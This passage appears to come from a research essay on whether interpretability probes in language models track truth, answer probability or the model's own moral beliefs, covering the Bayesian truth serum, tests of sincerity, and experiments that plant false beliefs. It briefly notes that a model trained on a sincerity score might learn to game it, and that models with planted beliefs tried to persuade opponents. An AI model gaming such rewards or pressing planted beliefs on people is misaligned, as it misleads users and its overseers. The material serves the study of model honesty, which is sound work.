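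The right effect is often unclear because it also depends on what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a liar as well as an honest speaker. Even on plain facts, a feature can be very good for detecting truth but bad for steering a model. Ying and colleagues found that steering with their general truth direction slightly lowered the odds of correct answers.

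### Does a probe read more than the answer?

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that probes for concepts like correctness and safety mainly detect how likely the model is to give each answer. They group all the texts that lead to the same answer and call the group's total probability the answer's "mass". If a model would write "Paris" in 70% of its replies and "It's Paris" in 20%, the answer Paris has a mass of 0.9.

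Yu and colleagues trained two probes to recognise correct answers, both with accurate labels. They trained the first only on questions where the model gave the correct answer more probability than a wrong one, and the second only on questions where the model gave the wrong answer more probability. They then tested both probes on the same new questions about science, social bias and safety, in four models, against a baseline that chose the answer with the most probable wording. In all 12 combinations of model and subject, the first probe beat the baseline and the second did worse than the baseline.

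They also trained a probe using only wrong answers. Each question came with two, and the probe learned to give a higher score to the one with more mass. On new science questions, this probe chose the correct answer 78% of the time in one Qwen model, compared with 50% for the baseline. In a larger Gemma model, the probe chose correctly 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the baseline.

These results seriously undermine the view that accurate labels are enough to make a probe track the truth, but they count less against the view that probes track the model's own beliefs. A model that prefers a wrong answer probably believes it. Labelling such answers "false" would then train a belief probe to output the opposite of what the model believes, which fits the results. So the experiment separates what is true from what the model believes, but it leaves open whether the probe tracks those beliefs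 or what the model is about to say.

In Mallen and colleagues' quirky models, probes in the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, even when the model gave the wrong answer it was trained to give for Bob. The reversal was also incomplete when models reasoned step by step. On school mathematics, a probe on a small Qwen model chose the right answer 79% of the time after training on questions where the model preferred the right answer, and 71% after training on the others. Answer probability therefore seems to be a large part of what many probes detect, though probably not all of it.

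For moral claims, researchers may learn nothing more from a probe than from asking the model. To show that the probe adds something, they would need cases where its score differs from the model's answer, and a reason to trust the score over the answer. For a sum, they can check which is right by doing the arithmetic, but they have no equivalent check for a moral claim about promises.

### Rewarding sincere answers

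If we can't check people's answers, we can still try to get them to answer sincerely. Drazen Prelec proposed a way to do this in 2004, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Suppose we ask a large group whether it is wrong to break a promise for convenience. Everyone starts out believing that either 80% or 40% of the group think it is wrong, and that the two are equally likely. Each person's own opinion is a little evidence about which percentage is correct.

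- Someone who thinks it is wrong now gives the 80% case a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3, and so predicts that 67% will answer "wrong".
- Someone who thinks it is not wrong gives the 80% case a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4, and so predicts 50%.

The score for an answer is

ln(share who gave the answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part of the rule, which we can leave out here, rewards accurate predictions. In the 80% case, the average prediction for "wrong" is about 63%, so that answer scores ln(0.80 / 0.63) = 0.24. The other scores work out in the same way:

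| What the group really thinks | Answering "wrong" | Answering "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% think it is wrong | 0.24 | −0.59 |
| 40% think it is wrong | −0.34 | 0.34 |

Someone who thinks it is wrong can expect 2/3 × 0.24 − 1/3 × 0.34, or about 0.05, for saying so, and about −0.28 for saying it is not wrong. Someone who thinks it is not wrong can expect about 0.11 for being honest and −0.19 for lying. So if everyone else is honest, each person does best by being honest too. This works because people who hold an opinion have reason to think it is more common than others realise.

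This calculation doesn't depend on whether breaking the promise is wrong. If everyone in the group had learned their opinion from the same mistaken book, all the scores would be the same. The rule rewards people for reporting their opinion honestly, even if that opinion is false.

In 2017, Prelec and colleagues proposed a related rule that does try to find the truth, by choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Their well-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to get it wrong. "No" is therefore more common than people predicted, and the rule chooses it even if most people said yes. This works when the minority knows something that the majority doesn't. But suppose 10% of a population belong to a sect with an unusual moral belief, and hardly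 anyone else has heard of it. Their answer will also be more common than people predicted, so the rule would choose it, and we couldn't check whether the sect was right the way we can check a state capital.

Using such rules on language models raises further problems. Copies of one model make the same mistakes, so they aren't independent respondents, and different models aren't fully independent either because they learn from much of the same text. Models also can't spend a payment, and if developers used the score as a training reward instead, the model might just learn which answers score well.

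It is also less clear what would count as a sincere report from a model. When people assert something, they vouch for believing it, which is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models mostly recognised such sentences as odd. But the beliefs the models thought such a speaker might hold didn't match what the same models would say if they held those beliefs. The models seemed to be applying a learned rule about the sentence.

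These scoring methods are therefore most useful for collecting labels from people, who may otherwise give the answer they think researchers want. Training a feature on these labels would be an improvement, but the feature would track people's sincere opinions, not necessarily the truth.

### What is left for moral claims?

The two remaining kinds of evidence for a moral claim are how stable the model's view is when it gets new information and arguments, and how that view affects what the model does.

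A test of stability should separate good reasons for a score to change from bad ones. Vivid wording like Sauter and Schirmer's shouldn't move the score for "wrong" much, and neither should reversing the order of two arguments. An especially interesting test would plant opposite moral views in two copies of a model and then give both the same facts and arguments. If the copies ended up agreeing, their final view would depend less on their starting views. They might still agree only because they had learned from the same text before the planting.

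Researchers could test whether the feature affects a model's decisions. They could give the model control of someone's calendar and a chance to break a promise for a more convenient appointment, then raise or lower the feature and see whether the model's choice changes. A change alone wouldn't rule out that the feature represents common opinion, because the model might keep the promise only because people would disapprove if it didn't. So the researchers could also tell the model that everyone involved thinks such promises don't matter. If the feature's score and the model's choice both stayed the same, it would be more plausible that the feature represents the model's own view. It would be less plausible if the score changed to match the opinion in the prompt, although some promises really do matter less when nobody minds.

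A stable view that guides action can still be wrong, as planted beliefs show. Slocum and colleagues planted several false beliefs in Qwen3-32B and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. They encouraged it to look for contradictions, but the extra thinking made almost no difference. In one example, the model considered 350°F, noted that this was the common advice, and still decided that cakes bake best at 450°F. In the Llama experiments, some models also tried to persuade their opponents.

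We know that those models were wrong because we know how to bake a cake. If training had given a model a mistaken moral view in the same way, the view might survive just as much argument and affect just as many decisions. Someone who thinks moral truth is whatever would survive enough reflection can reply that 1,200 tokens are not enough. That may be right, but we still wouldn't know how much reflection is enough, or whether a model that started with different views would end up in the same place. Stability and use can give us good reason to think that a feature reflects the model's moral view. We would have to argue about promises to decide whether that view is correct, because that is a moral question.
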